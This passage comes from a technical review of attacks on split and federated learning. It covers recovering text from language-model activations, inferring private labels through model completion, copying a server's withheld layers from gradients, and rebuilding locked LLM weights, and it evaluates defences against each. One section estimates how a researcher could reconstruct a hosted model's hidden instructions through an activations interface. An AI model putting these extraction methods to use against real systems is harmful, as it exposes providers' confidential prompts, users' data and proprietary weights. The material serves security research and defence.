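| Defence | Client layers before the observed cut | Perplexity compared with training locally | Tokens recovered, in points above the simple guess |
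|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding to 8 bits | 1 | 1.1 to 1.7 times as high | 91 to 92 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 2 | 3 to 4 times | 69 |
| Rounding to 8 bits | 3 | 54 to 69 times | 2 |
| Rounding to 4 bits, with noisy gradients | 1 to 3 | 63 to 171 times | About 0 |

*Ranges cover different numbers of server-trained layers. The perplexity figures are calculated from the reported differences in loss.*

Three client layers alone are not enough to protect text. Without rounding, the full four-step attack recovered over 97% of tokens at that depth. With rounding, as in the third row, the model predicted text more than 50 times worse than one trained locally, so the rounding had destroyed information that the model needed too.

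Jin and colleagues found the same conflict in much larger models when they compared three existing defences with their own, PrivPair. The results for the 3-billion-weight Llama model on banking requests are typical.

| Defence | BiSR's score | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999 | 64.4% |
| Noise on the embeddings | 0.818 | 51.2% |
| Noise on the activations | 0.999 | 48.8% |
| Distance-correlation penalty | 0.943 | 44.8% |
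| PrivPair | 0.000 | 62.2% |

*The model's accuracy was 39.5% before fine-tuning.*

Adding noise to the activations erased more than half of the model's gain from fine-tuning and didn't reduce the leak. BiSR scored at least 0.949 against this defence across all four models and three datasets. The distance-correlation penalty stopped BiSR for one model on the mental health conversations, where the score fell to 0.137, but the model could then barely produce a sensible reply.

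Jin and colleagues attribute this to the overlap between text and labels. The server can read the client's text with the same next-token predictor that the client is trying to improve. Noise strong enough to prevent this also stops the training. If the noise is weak enough for training to work, the server gets better at decoding the text as the predictor improves. Image classifiers have less of this problem because their labels contain little information about the picture.

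PrivPair is designed to avoid the conflict with two small networks that stay on the client. One distorts the activations before they leave, and the other corrects what the server sends back. The client trains the two networks together on public text, so the corrections match the distortions. BiSR scored at most 0.273 against PrivPair on any model and dataset, and accuracy stayed close to that of the unprotected model. The extra training added about 40% to the total time in the longest comparison.

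These results favour PrivPair because BiSR was trained to decode undistorted activations. Jin and colleagues didn't retrain it because, they argued, the server can't access the distorting network and so can't produce matching pairs of text and distorted activations. Some attacks on images work without such pairs by training a substitute network whose activations resemble the client's. Nobody has yet reported trying this against PrivPair.

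### Broken tests and broken defences

A low recovery score can mean that the defence works or that the attack was badly built. In November 2026, Politis and Pappas (2026), in *Separating Measurement Failures from Defence Failures in Split Language-Model Privacy*, went back over a series of privacy claims from one research programme and sorted them into five groups:

- breach: a working attack exceeds the limit set in advance;
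- non-detection: a working attack stays within the limit, although a stronger one might not;
- undetermined: some tests are missing or failed their own checks;
- invalid: an error means that the score measured something else;
- out of scope: the claim covers an attacker whom the experiment didn't test.

An attack counts as working only if it finds a leak in an unprotected system and finds nothing when the data are shuffled. The decoy system's activations passed a fair test in its original evaluation, but the claim based on that test was too broad because the result didn't apply to a server that also receives gradients.

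One result was invalid because the evaluators mistakenly paired each activation with the token after the one it represented. As a result, they measured how well an attacker could predict the next token instead of how well it could recover the input. A low score on that test doesn't show that the input is safe.

Leaks found by a working attack still count when other attacks are faulty. In one set of experiments with 19 system designs, only 4 of the 24 planned attacks passed their checks. Those four found leaks in 13 designs, and the other six designs failed for reasons unrelated to privacy. Repairing the other 20 attacks could only have revealed more leaks. In a later pilot, an attack that estimated the amount of punctuation in a text scored about 40 times the permitted limit, so the researchers suspected that the attack was faulty. The attack passed its checks, which showed that the fault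 was in the defence.

The paper also warns against a statistical method that estimates how much information the activations contain about the text. The method gives only a lower bound. It can return zero even when the client sends its text unprotected, so a result near zero isn't evidence of safety.

Georgios Politis and Evangelos Pappas, both affiliated with Setloop.io, wrote all three of these 2026 preprints. The November paper reanalyses the September paper's results and repeats the October paper's. In it, they acknowledge that the experiments under review share code, text collections and trained models, and that they knew the outcomes when they chose which experiments to include. The three papers are therefore not independent evidence, and their agreement shouldn't add much confidence. Jin and colleagues provide a better check on the general finding that activations reveal text, because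 they are a different group and ran a different attack on larger models. However, they have an interest in showing that defences other than their own fail.

### Hidden text behind a research interface

The host of a model has the text of a researcher's prompts unless the researcher runs the first layers locally. Even then, the host knows the model's weights, so it could recover most of the text without breaking the protocol.

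The owner also risks revealing confidential text to researchers if the interface returns activations computed from it. That text could be users' conversations, training data or the hidden instructions that a company puts in front of a user's prompt. Evidence from GPT-2 suggests that the activations are about as sensitive as the text itself, and so not a safe substitute for it.

All the strong attacks in this section assume that the attacker has the model's lower layers, or at least their original version. A researcher using a closed model doesn't have them, but an interface that returns activations can substitute for them. The researcher can send a candidate text and compare its activations with those of the hidden text. With 32 candidates per position and keeping two partial texts, the search that Politis and Pappas used would take about 2,000 queries for a 32-token passage. An attacker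 without a shortlist of likely tokens might need up to 1.6 million.

To make a shortlist, the attacker must translate activations into likely tokens. The linear map in the four-step attack relies on the model's token embeddings, which the provider of a closed model wouldn't reveal. A researcher could instead collect pairs of known texts and activations through the interface and train a decoder to predict the tokens. In the September preprint, such a decoder got at most about 28.5% of tokens right on unprotected activations from the 14th layer of a small Qwen model, compared with 4.4% for always guessing the most common token. That figure is generous, because the decoder's best training round was chosen using the test data. However, a decoder that lists 32 candidates can be much less accurate than one that must get the token right on its first guess, because the attacker can test the candidates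 and eliminate the wrong ones.

Pairs of known texts and activations also help an attacker undo a secret rotation. In the November paper's results for a model with 27 billion weights, an attacker needed an estimated 258 pairs to recover half of the tokens from rotated activations after the first layer, and 618 after the eighth. Undoing a rotation is simpler than replacing several unknown layers, so an attacker would probably need more pairs for a closed model.

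None of these studies tested the whole attack through an interface to a closed model, and the model's owner could make it harder. Candidate testing works only if the researcher can recreate the conditions in which the hidden text was processed, including the model version and everything that came before the text. If the service always puts its own instructions before the researcher's prompt, the researcher can't place a candidate at the very beginning, where the hidden instructions start. Limiting the number of queries would also hinder the attack, especially for an attacker without a good shortlist.

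The simplest protection is to return activations only for the tokens the researcher supplied. This blocks SipIt and the four-step attack, which need an activation for every hidden token. Some trace of the hidden text remains, because in a causal model the activations for the researcher's tokens also depend on any instructions before them. Nikolaou and colleagues' proof implies that the activation for the last token alone almost always identifies the entire text, but they have no efficient way to recover the text from it and leave that problem to future work.

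## What is a model completion attack, and what does it need?

In a model completion attack, a party that holds only the lower layers of a network (those nearest the input) adds its own output layers and trains them on a few labelled examples. It can then predict labels that another party wants to keep private.

*Label Inference Attacks Against Vertical Federated Learning* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the attack for vertical federated learning, in which the attacker and the label holder have different facts about the same people. In one example, a car rental company has labels for its customers' risk but knows little else about them, so it pays a bank to contribute more information. The bank would be the attacker. It runs only its own lower layers and wants to learn the risk labels.

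### Completing the model

During training, the returned gradients push the bank's layers towards producing activations that help predict the labels. The bank keeps those layers afterwards. The passive form of the attack has four steps.

1. The attacker follows the protocol until training ends.
2. It adds new layers with random weights, called the inference head, on top of its own trained layers.
3. It trains the combined network on its few labelled examples and its many unlabelled ones.
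4. It runs any record it likes through the network and reads off the predicted label. The record doesn't have to come from the shared training data.

The third step uses semi-supervised learning, which trains a network on both labelled and unlabelled examples. For images and tables, Fu and colleagues used a method called MixMatch. The network predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and MixMatch makes each prediction slightly more confident. With the settings they used, a prediction of 60% for one class and 40% for another becomes about 62% and 38%. MixMatch then blends pairs of examples, along with their labels, and trains the network on the blends.

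The attacker needs labelled examples, and Fu and colleagues suggest that a company could buy a few dozen from its own employees. The attacker needs nothing more from the other party, so *A Survey of Privacy Threats and Defense in Vertical Federated Learning* (2024) classes model completion as an attack on a finished model.

### Results on six datasets

Fu and colleagues divided each dataset between two parties. They cut photographs down the middle, split each text in two, and divided up the columns of a table of advertising clicks. For the medical dataset, each party received different tissue images from the same patient. The text experiment used BERT, an early public language model, for the lower layers.

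| Dataset | Labelled examples | Shared model | Passive, training records | Passive, new records | Active, training records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 40 | 82.8% | 80.2% | 63.0% | 84.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 400 | 75.1% | 62.7% | 43.2% | 67.3% |
| CINIC-10 | 40 | 73.7% | 72.1% | 54.4% | 78.2% |
| Yahoo Answers (text) | 100 | 71.7% | 63.4% | 63.7% | 64.2% |
| Criteo (advertising clicks) | 100 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 67.9% | 68.8% |
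| Breast tissue images | 70 | 0.834 | 0.761 | 0.752 | 0.782 |

*Accuracy of the shared model on new records, and of the attacks. A CIFAR-100 answer counts as correct if the right class is among the top five guesses. The breast tissue scores are F1 scores, which suit datasets with unequal classes.*

On the photographs, the attack did much better with training records than with new ones, presumably because the attacker's layers had learned from gradients that depended on the training records' labels. The Criteo result is less impressive than it looks because the task has only two classes, so random guessing would be right half the time.

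To check that the trained layers were responsible for the attack's success, Fu and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 attack with random lower layers. With ten labelled pictures, one per class, the attacker inferred 65.5% of the training labels using its trained layers and 11.6% using random ones. With 320, the figures were 85.4% and 32.9%. They had left out MixMatch's usual flipping and cropping of images so that the method would also work on other kinds of data. Those steps would probably have helped an attacker with random layers more, so the real gap may be smaller. *LEA* (2026), which proposes a label attack that needs no labelled examples, also notes that completion depends heavily on having adequate labelled examples.

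The attack's accuracy also depends on the attacker's share of the features. On Criteo, the passive attack barely worked when the attacker held one-eighth of the features, but both forms exceeded 65% accuracy once the attacker held more than 35%.

An attacker can also use inferred labels to predict other private data. In a test on 569 breast cancer patients, an attacker who knew 40 diagnoses inferred the rest with 86.3% accuracy. Using those diagnoses as an extra input raised the attacker's accuracy at predicting another private measurement, the tumour's average radius, from 64.4% to 72.4%.

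### Making the shared model rely on the attacker

In the active form of the attack, the attacker changes how it updates its layers during training. If its layers improve faster than the other party's, the upper layers come to rely on them more, and the gradients sent back to the attacker carry more useful information about the labels.

Simply taking larger steps could make the weights overshoot and swing back and forth, so Fu and colleagues wrote an optimizer (the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates) that sets a separate multiplier for each weight. It divides the weight's current smoothed gradient by the previous one, adds 1 and limits the result to between 1 and 5. If the gradient hasn't changed, the multiplier is 2. If it has reversed, the sum is 0, which the lower limit raises to 1. The optimizer therefore stops speeding up a weight that has started to swing.

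The active attack beat the passive one on every dataset, by 6.1 percentage points on the CINIC-10 training records but only 0.5 on Criteo. The active attack would be hard to notice from the shared model's performance, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by only 1.4 points and the score on the breast tissue images rose slightly. The attacker trains its layers unusually fast but sends their real outputs, so it never forges a message.

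### Reading labels from the gradients

Fu and colleagues' third attack, direct label inference, needs neither labelled examples nor a trained model. It works when there are no upper layers and the server just adds up the class scores that each party sends.

Because the server only adds the scores, the gradient for each of the attacker's scores equals the gradient for the total. As in UnSplit's label attack, only the correct class has a negative gradient.

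The attack inferred every training label correctly on all six datasets. It can't label new records because the attacker receives no gradients after training, but the attacker can use the inferred labels to carry out a completion attack. In split learning proper, the server's upper layers lie between the class scores and the attacker, so the signs of the returned gradients don't identify the label.

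Direct inference is also easier to disrupt than completion. A defence that sends only some of the gradients and adds noise to them reduced the direct inference attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 39%, with almost no harm to the shared model. The attacker could still use the labels it inferred for completion, though it wouldn't know which ones were right.

### Do the lower layers learn the labels?

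*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) disputes the 2022 explanation. It argues that the lower layers mostly extract features, such as the shapes in a picture, and that the upper layers map those features to labels. If so, completion would succeed mainly when the features happen to correspond to the labels.

They estimated the mutual information between each layer's output and the labels, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. On five image datasets, mutual information rose with depth, and its peak in the upper layers was 13 to 307 times its peak in the lower layers. When they divided the images among more parties, the lower layers' outputs became less informative and the upper layers contributed more to predicting the labels, an effect they call "model compensation".

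Results in *VMask* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) fit this account. On a tabular version of MNIST, model completion inferred 80.7% of labels with two parties and 36.7% with four. With eight parties it inferred 21.0%, slightly less than the 21.6% inferred by an attacker with random lower layers.

Liu and colleagues also give a proof that the information must rise with depth, but it doesn't establish this for one party's layers. A layer computes its output from its input, so the output can't contain more information about the label than the input does. The proof assumes that the input adds no information about the label once the output is known, which would mean that both contain the same amount. The measured rise probably means that deeper layers make the information easier to extract, which is also what an attacker with a small inference head needs. The total amount of information about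 the label can rise at the cut, where the upper layers combine several parties' data.

In another experiment, Liu and colleagues gave the networks new tasks with fewer classes, such as separating odd digits from even ones. The shared model did about as well as before, but the completion attack's score on MNIST fell from 93.9% to 18.7%. Most of that fall comes from the scoring method. To compare tasks with different numbers of classes, they divided the attacker's accuracy by the accuracy of random guessing and multiplied by 10%, the accuracy of random guessing on the original ten-class task. A perfect attack on a two-class task therefore scores 100 ÷ 50 × 10 = 20%, and a score of 18.7% means the attacker classified about 93% of digits correctly as odd or even.

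The experiment on the position of the cut is more convincing because the task stays the same. Liu and colleagues kept the total number of layers fixed and moved some from the attacker to the label holder.

| Dataset | Cut at 2nd-to-last layer | 3rd-to-last | 4th-to-last | 5th-to-last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.5% | 96.2% | 95.2% | 93.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 40.6% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| CINIC-10 | 52.8% | 41.2% | 30.8% | 26.5% |
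| SVHN (house numbers) | 83.9% | 81.0% | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.8% | 78.5% | 75.4% | 64.7% |

*Accuracy of the completion attack with two parties.*

The shared model's accuracy barely changed and usually rose a little. Completion stayed well above chance on every dataset after the cut moved by three layers. Liu and colleagues say that this move brings attacks close to random guessing, but that is true only of a second attack they tested, which sorts the activations into clusters without training a head. On CINIC-10, clustering fell from 44.3% to 13.8%, where guessing would score 10%. They acknowledge that moving the cut also has a drawback, because a server can more easily rebuild the inputs from the activations when the client has fewer layers.

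These results only partly revise the 2022 explanation. Fu and colleagues had already written that the attack depends on how close the attacker's layers are to the output. Their comparison with random layers still holds, since training on the other party's labels clearly made the lower layers more useful. Liu and colleagues give a better idea of when completion will be weak, namely when the cut is early or when many parties each hold a small part of the data. Comparing these layers with ones trained on the same images without labels would help show how much the labels contribute.

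### Hiding the attacker's own layers

Changing the gradients is a poor defence against model completion. Fu and colleagues tried adding noise, sending fewer gradients, rounding them, and a combination of methods. Rounding brought the active attack's accuracy on CIFAR-10 down to about 25%, but it also reduced the shared model's accuracy from 81% to about 60%. The combination weakened the attack by about as much and reduced the shared model's accuracy to about 40%. The shared model suffers because it and the attack both depend on the attacker's lower layers.

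VMask keeps the layers well trained but stops the attacker from holding them. It uses secret sharing, which splits each weight into two random-looking numbers that add up to the real one. In the worked example, the client's weight of 3 might become 10 for the client and −7 for the server. With an input of 2, the client computes 20 and the server −14, which add up to the correct activation, 6. VMask also splits the input into shares, and a standard protocol lets the parties multiply shared numbers without revealing them.

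Sharing every layer would be slow, so Tan and colleagues looked for the layers that matter most. In LeNet5, a small image classifier, replacing only the first layer with random weights reduced the attack's accuracy on MNIST to 54.8%, compared with 83.7% when only the fifth was replaced. Later layers depend on the basic features that the first one extracts, so without it the attacker must retrain much more of the network.

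The label holder chooses which layers to hide by attacking a model of its own. It trains a "shadow model" with the same architecture as the attacker's layers on auxiliary data typically 1% to 5% the size of the attacker's dataset. After each pass through the data, it runs a completion attack on the shadow model. It then hides more layers, starting with those that have had the largest gradients so far, until the attack's accuracy falls below a chosen limit.

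| Lower layers and task | No defence | VMask | Random lower layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 72.9% | 17.5% | 16.9% |
| DistilBERT, types of question | 40.4% | 28.5% | 19.6% |
| DistilBERT, news topics | 51.6% | 38.2% | 28.7% |

*Accuracy of the completion attack. DistilBERT is a small language model with 67 million weights.*

The shared models' accuracy changed by less than half a percentage point. Tan and colleagues report that VMask reduces the attack to the level of random lower layers, but on DistilBERT the attack stayed about eight points above that level on average. They emphasise that training DistilBERT with VMask took only 1.8 times as long as usual. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, they measured a slowdown of about 21 times, though fully cryptographic methods were usually much slower.

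VMask assumes that the attacker follows the protocol, but even such an attacker sees what goes into a hidden layer and what comes out. If the layer is fully connected, the attacker can solve for its weights when a batch contains at least as many independent inputs as the layer has input values. Tan and colleagues therefore recommend small batches, and they point out that the weights change after each batch.

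That advice is harder to follow in a transformer, where every token is a separate input to the layer. DistilBERT's layers mostly take 768 values, and 16 texts of 50 tokens would already provide 800 inputs. Under the corresponding formula for convolutional layers, the grid of weights must be at least 18 by 18 for a 32-pixel image with ordinary settings, but VGG13, one of the tested networks, normally uses 3 by 3 grids. An attacker might therefore recover some of the weights that VMask is supposed to hide, and the published accuracies don't include an attempt to do so.

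### Completing a hosted model

Training a probe on a hosted model's activations is close to model completion, except that the lower layers stay on the owner's machines. The probe may need few labelled examples for the same reason that completion does. But the researcher gets only the probe's own weights and needs another activation from the host for each new prediction, so the probe can't make new predictions after access ends.

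A model completion attack produces a usable copy only if the attacker has the model's lower layers. A split-learning client has them, and in the Train-ME attack it trains replacements for the server's layers. A researcher might have them if the owner built the hosted model from an openly released one. If the owner kept the released layers unchanged and trained only new ones on top, the researcher can download exact copies of all the layers below the new ones. If the owner fine-tuned the whole model, the released layers only approximate the hosted model's lower layers.

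*Grey-box Extraction of Natural Language Models* (Zanella-Béguelin, Tople and colleagues, 2021) tested both situations on text classifiers made of a public language model and one private output layer. When the owner had left the public part unchanged, a small number of ordinary-looking queries produced a copy that nearly always gave the same answers as the original. The attacker can compute the activations independently, so only the private layer is unknown. If each activation has 768 values and the interface returns exact class scores, 769 independent queries would in principle determine that layer's weights and constant terms. When the owner had also fine-tuned the public part, combining algebra with ordinary training still worked better than training alone for the same number of queries.

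Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, studied an attack on fine-tuned models that uses no algebra. The victim model and the attacker's copy both started from a public model such as BERT, and the attacker trained the copy on the victim's outputs. The queries could be random sequences of words, adapted to each task by simple rules. The copy cost a few hundred dollars and performed only slightly worse than the victim.

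Those victim models classified texts or answered questions about them, which is a much narrower task than generating text. In the 2021 study, only one layer was wholly private. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well a completion attack would copy a large generative model whose owner had retrained many layers.

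## Can a client copy the server's layers from gradients?

A few researchers have studied whether a client can steal the server's layers, which reverses the usual split-learning attack. The client chooses its own queries and tries to obtain the server's weights or a working substitute. This makes the attack the closest published match to a researcher trying to copy a hosted model.

### Finding a single weight

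In the worked example, the activation 6, the label 5 and the returned gradient −2 leave two candidates for the server's weight *w*, 1/2 and 1/3. The client can find out which is correct with a second query that sends the activation 3 and the label 5. The server returns −3.5 if *w* is 1/2 and about −2.67 if *w* is 1/3.

This works only if the weight stays the same between the two queries. In training, the server would update its weight from 0.5 to 0.74 after the first query, and the second query would return about −4.11. No single weight fits both −2 and −4.11. A client who knew the step size could allow for the update, but the two candidates would then give −4.11 and −4.05, which are much harder to tell apart. Other clients' examples would also change the weight in ways the attacker can't calculate.

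The client can also find a fixed weight by trial and error. It raises the activation until the returned gradient reaches zero, which happens at 10. The loss is then at its minimum, so the server's output must equal the label, which is 5. The client now knows that 10*w* = 5, even though the server never revealed an output. Real networks have too many weights for the algebra, but attackers can still use gradients to find inputs whose outputs they know.

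### Five ways to copy the withheld layers

Li, Rakin and colleagues (2023), in *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning*, studied an attacker who is one of several clients in split federated learning. The attacker has the client's layers with their weights. It also knows the loss function and the architecture of the server's layers, but not the server's weights. It can make gradient queries, in which it sends an activation with a label and receives the gradient. The server does not return predictions, which honest clients don't need for training.

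That refusal blocks ordinary model extraction, which trains a copy on the model's answers. Li and colleagues proposed five ways to train a copy without any answers.

| Attack | Data the attacker needs | How it trains the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Craft-ME | None | Adjusts made-up inputs until the server's loss is low for a chosen label, then trains on them |
| GAN-ME | None | Trains a generator to produce such inputs |
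| GM-ME | Labelled auxiliary data | Adjusts the copy until its gradients match the server's |
| Train-ME | Some of the training data | Trains on the real labels, without gradient queries |
| SoftTrain-ME | Some of the training data | Uses gradients for right and wrong labels to estimate the server's probabilities, then trains on those |

Craft-ME and GAN-ME require the attacker to have the client's layers. The server returns a gradient with respect to the activation, and the attacker backpropagates it through those layers to find how each pixel should change. If the server confidently classifies the resulting image as a cat, the attacker uses it as a training example for cats, even if it doesn't look like one.

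GM-ME is a gradual version of the two-query calculation. Suppose the attacker's copy has a weight of 0.4. For the activation 6 and the label 5, the copy's gradient is −2.08, close to the server's −2. For the activation 3, the copy's gradient is −3.04 and the server's is −3.5. The second query shows that the copy is wrong, so the attacker adjusts the copy's weight to reduce the difference.

SoftTrain-ME exploits the fact that gradients can reveal predictions the server refuses to return. Suppose the server gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the activation is a single number. The client sends the same activation twice, once with each label, and receives gradients of −1 and 4. Weighted by the probabilities, the gradients sum to zero: 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 4 = 0. With the usual classification loss, this holds for any number of classes, so a client who queries one activation under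 every possible label can usually solve for the server's probabilities. With ten classes, this takes ten gradient queries, compared with one query if the server returned predictions.

### How well the copies work

The main experiment used VGG-11, an image classifier with 11 layers, on CIFAR-10. The original network scored 91.89% on test images, and its weights stayed fixed during the attack. The attacker could make 100,000 gradient queries, about a hundredth as many as the exchanges in Gupta and Raskar's training run on the same dataset.

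| Layers withheld by the server | Layers held by the attacker | Attacks without training data | Train-ME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 80% to 85% | 90.82% |
| 8 | 3 | 12% to 35% | 70.28% |

*Test accuracy of the copied networks. Random guessing would score 10%.*

When the server withheld five layers, an attacker with no real photographs could build a network that classified at least four in five test images correctly. The same attacks did much worse against eight withheld layers, with accuracy ranging from barely better than guessing to about one in three. The accuracy of the Train-ME attack fell by about 20 percentage points but stayed well above the paper's baseline of 49.64%.

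Train-ME makes no gradient queries, yet it produced a better copy than the attacks that learned from gradients alone. Like model completion, it builds on lower layers that are already trained, so its 90.82% score reflects what the client's six layers had already learned more than what the gradients reveal. The attacks without training data are better evidence about gradients, and their performance fell sharply when the server withheld more layers.

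One likely reason for the collapse is that a made-up picture can have a low loss without looking real, since an image classifier can assign high confidence to patterns that no camera would produce. When the attacker holds most of the layers, the activations at the cut have already lost much of the irrelevant detail, so the copy can still learn the boundaries between classes from made-up pictures. An attacker with only three layers has to learn far more of the network from far less realistic examples.

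Li and colleagues also tried budgets of 10,000 and 1,000 gradient queries. Such a limit can restrain only attacks that use gradients, so Train-ME would produce the same copy even with no gradient queries.

The results were weaker on CIFAR-100, on photographs from ImageNet and against ResNet-20. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so 100,000 queries average 1,000 per class instead of 10,000. The attacker also has to learn more boundaries between classes.

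All of these scores measure accuracy. They don't measure fidelity, the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same answer, and two networks that each score 90% can make different mistakes. Accuracy is enough for an attacker who just wants free use of a good classifier, but studying the original's weaknesses requires a copy with high fidelity.

### When the server's weights keep changing

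The fixed weights in the main experiment correspond to fine-tuning, where the server's layers start well trained and change little. In training from scratch, the server's layers start with random weights and change a lot. Li and colleagues report a copy accuracy of 85.99% for that case, with two layers withheld according to their table but five according to their text.

A year later, the same group published *EMGAN* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which reports that the average and spread of the gradients returned for one unchanged query change greatly during training. Under these conditions, the earlier gradient-based attacks lost more than 40 percentage points of accuracy. With five layers withheld and no training data, GAN-ME's copy was only 45.45% accurate.

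Their new attack, also called EMGAN, starts building the copy at the beginning of training instead of at the end. An attacker without data repeats four steps.

1. It picks one of ten generators and produces images for randomly chosen labels.
2. It adds a faint version of one generated image to another, to make the collection more varied.
3. It runs the mixtures through the client's layers, sends the activations and labels to the server, and trains its copy of the server's layers on the same activations and labels.
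4. It works backwards from the returned gradients to update the generator, so that the server classifies the next mixtures more confidently.

The attacker uses ten generators because a single one tended to produce nearly identical pictures for a given class. The attacker also mixes the images before the server sees them, because if they were mixed afterwards, the results might no longer resemble anything the server had learned to recognise.

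This attack produced a copy with 81.25% accuracy, while the original scored 89.18%. Most of the improvement over GAN-ME came from the early start, which raised the accuracy from 45.45% to 74.06%. Using ten generators added about 1.4 points, and mixing added 5.8.

The early start helped because the generator produced different images as the server's layers changed, and the copy learned from all of them. When the researchers gave the attacker consistent gradients instead, the copy learned faster at first but ended up less accurate. Copies started 50, 100 or 150 passes into training also ended up less accurate. So changing weights can defeat an attacker who combines replies as if they came from one network, as in the one-weight example, but can help an attacker who only needs varied training examples.

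An attacker with a few real photographs can mix them with the generated ones. The table compares this version of EMGAN with Train-ME and a version of Train-ME that also starts early.

| Real training images | Train-ME | Train-ME, started early | EMGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 71.71% | 76.34% | 83.65% |
| 100 | 80.78% | 82.00% | 84.35% |
| 200 | 83.35% | 84.56% | 85.85% |

*Accuracy of copies of five withheld layers, made while the original was training.*

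Neither version of Train-ME learns from gradient queries, so the gap between the last two columns roughly measures how much gradients, and the images made with them, contribute. The gap is 7.3 points when the attacker has 50 real images but only 1.3 points with 200 (20 per class), so gradients helped mainly when the attacker had very little data.

Real photographs can even make the attack worse when they cover too few classes. In one test, each client had images from only two of the ten classes. The attacker with 50 real images made a copy that scored 19.49%, about what a network that recognised only two classes would score. The attacker without data could generate images for every label, and its copy scored 65.47%, slightly higher than the original network's 63.25%.

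In the *EMGAN* paper's experiments, longer training probably helped the attacker, while adding clients without it seems to have made the attack harder. The paper concludes that attacks improve with more clients, because with 50 real images the copy scored 83.65% in a group of five clients and 87.93% in a group of ten. But the larger group took turns and trained for twice as many passes. When ten clients trained for the original number of passes, the copy scored only 78.28%.

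### Weakening the client's layers

Li and colleagues' first defence is L1 regularization, which is meant to make the client's layers less useful to an attacker. It adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a chosen strength multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the client's weights. In the worked example, a strength of 0.1 would add 0.3 to the loss for the client's weight of 3. The penalty pulls every weight towards zero with the same force, however small the weight already is, so many weights end up at or near zero. The client's layers then extract fewer useful features, and an attacker who builds on them has more left to learn.

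The honest network relies on the same layers, so its accuracy drops too. The researchers later acknowledged that the defence "sacrifices model accuracy significantly". Fu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to stop model completion.

The server could also give clients fewer layers. Li, Chen and colleagues found that this worked against EMGAN, but it makes the clients' inputs easier to reconstruct. For CIFAR-10, they gave clients six layers, the fewest that kept the reconstruction error above 0.025. The five layers the server kept in their experiments were therefore the most it could withhold while meeting that privacy standard.

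The 2024 paper proposes a different defence, in which the server sends no gradient to a client whose loss falls below a multiple of the average. An attacker with 50 photographs soon fits them almost perfectly, and a generator learns to make pictures that produce a low loss. Honest clients with thousands of varied photographs have higher losses. The defence reduced EMGAN's accuracy to about 75% when the attacker had a few real images and to 38% when it had none.

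This filter fails when honest clients also have very little data, such as when each client is one person's phone, because their losses look like the attacker's. Clients can also influence their own losses. An attacker might raise its loss by mislabeling some examples, but the paper doesn't test this.

Other researchers have worked on proving theft after it happens. *Server-Enforced Watermarking in U-Shaped Split Federated Learning* (2025), which cites EMGAN, lets the server put a watermark in the model, a hidden feature that identifies its owner. *Adversarial Example Based Fingerprinting for Robust Copyright Protection in Split Learning* (2025) uses specially altered inputs to check whose model produced the outputs. These marks are useful only if the copy inherits them. Train-ME trains the copy's upper layers on the attacker's own labelled data without imitating the server's outputs, so the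 copy might not inherit a mark in those layers.

Most of the evidence on whether clients can copy the server's layers comes from one group working with small image classifiers. The group has published the code for both papers as *SFL MEA*, with separate programs for attacks on fixed and changing weights, so others can check the results. In 2024 the group described split federated learning as an emerging technique without practical deployments, which may partly explain why this attack has received less attention than attacks on clients' data.

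### Language models with missing layers

Two studies of language models test a related attack, in which someone who has part of a model tries to rebuild the rest from its outputs, without gradients from the owner. In both studies, the researchers used the attack to test their own method of protecting weights, so they had an interest in seeing the attack fail.

*Taylor Unswift* (2024) describes a way to release a language model while hiding some of the weights in its MLP layers, the fully connected parts of each block. To test whether an attacker could relearn those weights, the researchers replaced them with random numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model with about 8 billion weights, and trained the replacements to reproduce the original's outputs on a large collection of web text. The rebuilt model was useless as a language model, with a perplexity on Wikipedia articles of 256.62 according to the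 results table and 265.62 according to the text, compared with 12.72 for the original.

One failed attack doesn't rule out success by a better or longer one. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (2026) examines the resources needed for recovery. Its attacker has part of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million weights, and rebuilds the locked parts in two phases. The attacker first trains each replacement to imitate what the corresponding locked part adds to the numbers passing through it, then trains the rebuilt model on the highest-scoring next tokens in the original model's outputs.

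The rebuilt model was still improving when the researchers reached their largest training budget. They conclude that full recovery would take at least that much, which they call "not negligible" compared with training a similar model from scratch. This minimum applies to the attack they ran, and a more efficient attack could need less. They also found that recovery was more efficient when the attacker used text close to what the owner had used when locking the model, but an outsider usually wouldn't have such text.

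These attackers were worse off than Li and colleagues' client in one respect, because the missing weights in *Taylor Unswift* were spread through the model, whereas a split-learning client has an unbroken run of lower layers. Researchers would need to compare the two arrangements in the same language model to find out how much this matters.

### The researcher's advantages and disadvantages

A researcher querying a hosted model has an advantage over Li and colleagues' client because the weights stay fixed while the owner offers the same version. The researcher can repeat a query, compare replies from different weeks, and collect all the data before starting to build a copy.

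The more important advantage is that a hosted model returns its outputs, which is usually the purpose of the service. Li and colleagues found ordinary extraction far easier once the server allowed predictions, so they treated blocking predictions as the first condition for protecting the server's layers. The owner of a hosted model can't block predictions without closing the service. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that providers can monitor queries for suspicious patterns, add small errors to the outputs and restrict access, but these measures trade off against the quality of the service.

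A researcher's disadvantages are at least as large as the advantages. A researcher using a closed model usually has no exact copies of its layers, while every attack in the main experiment began with exact copies of at least three of the network's 11 layers. With only three, the attacks without training data barely worked.

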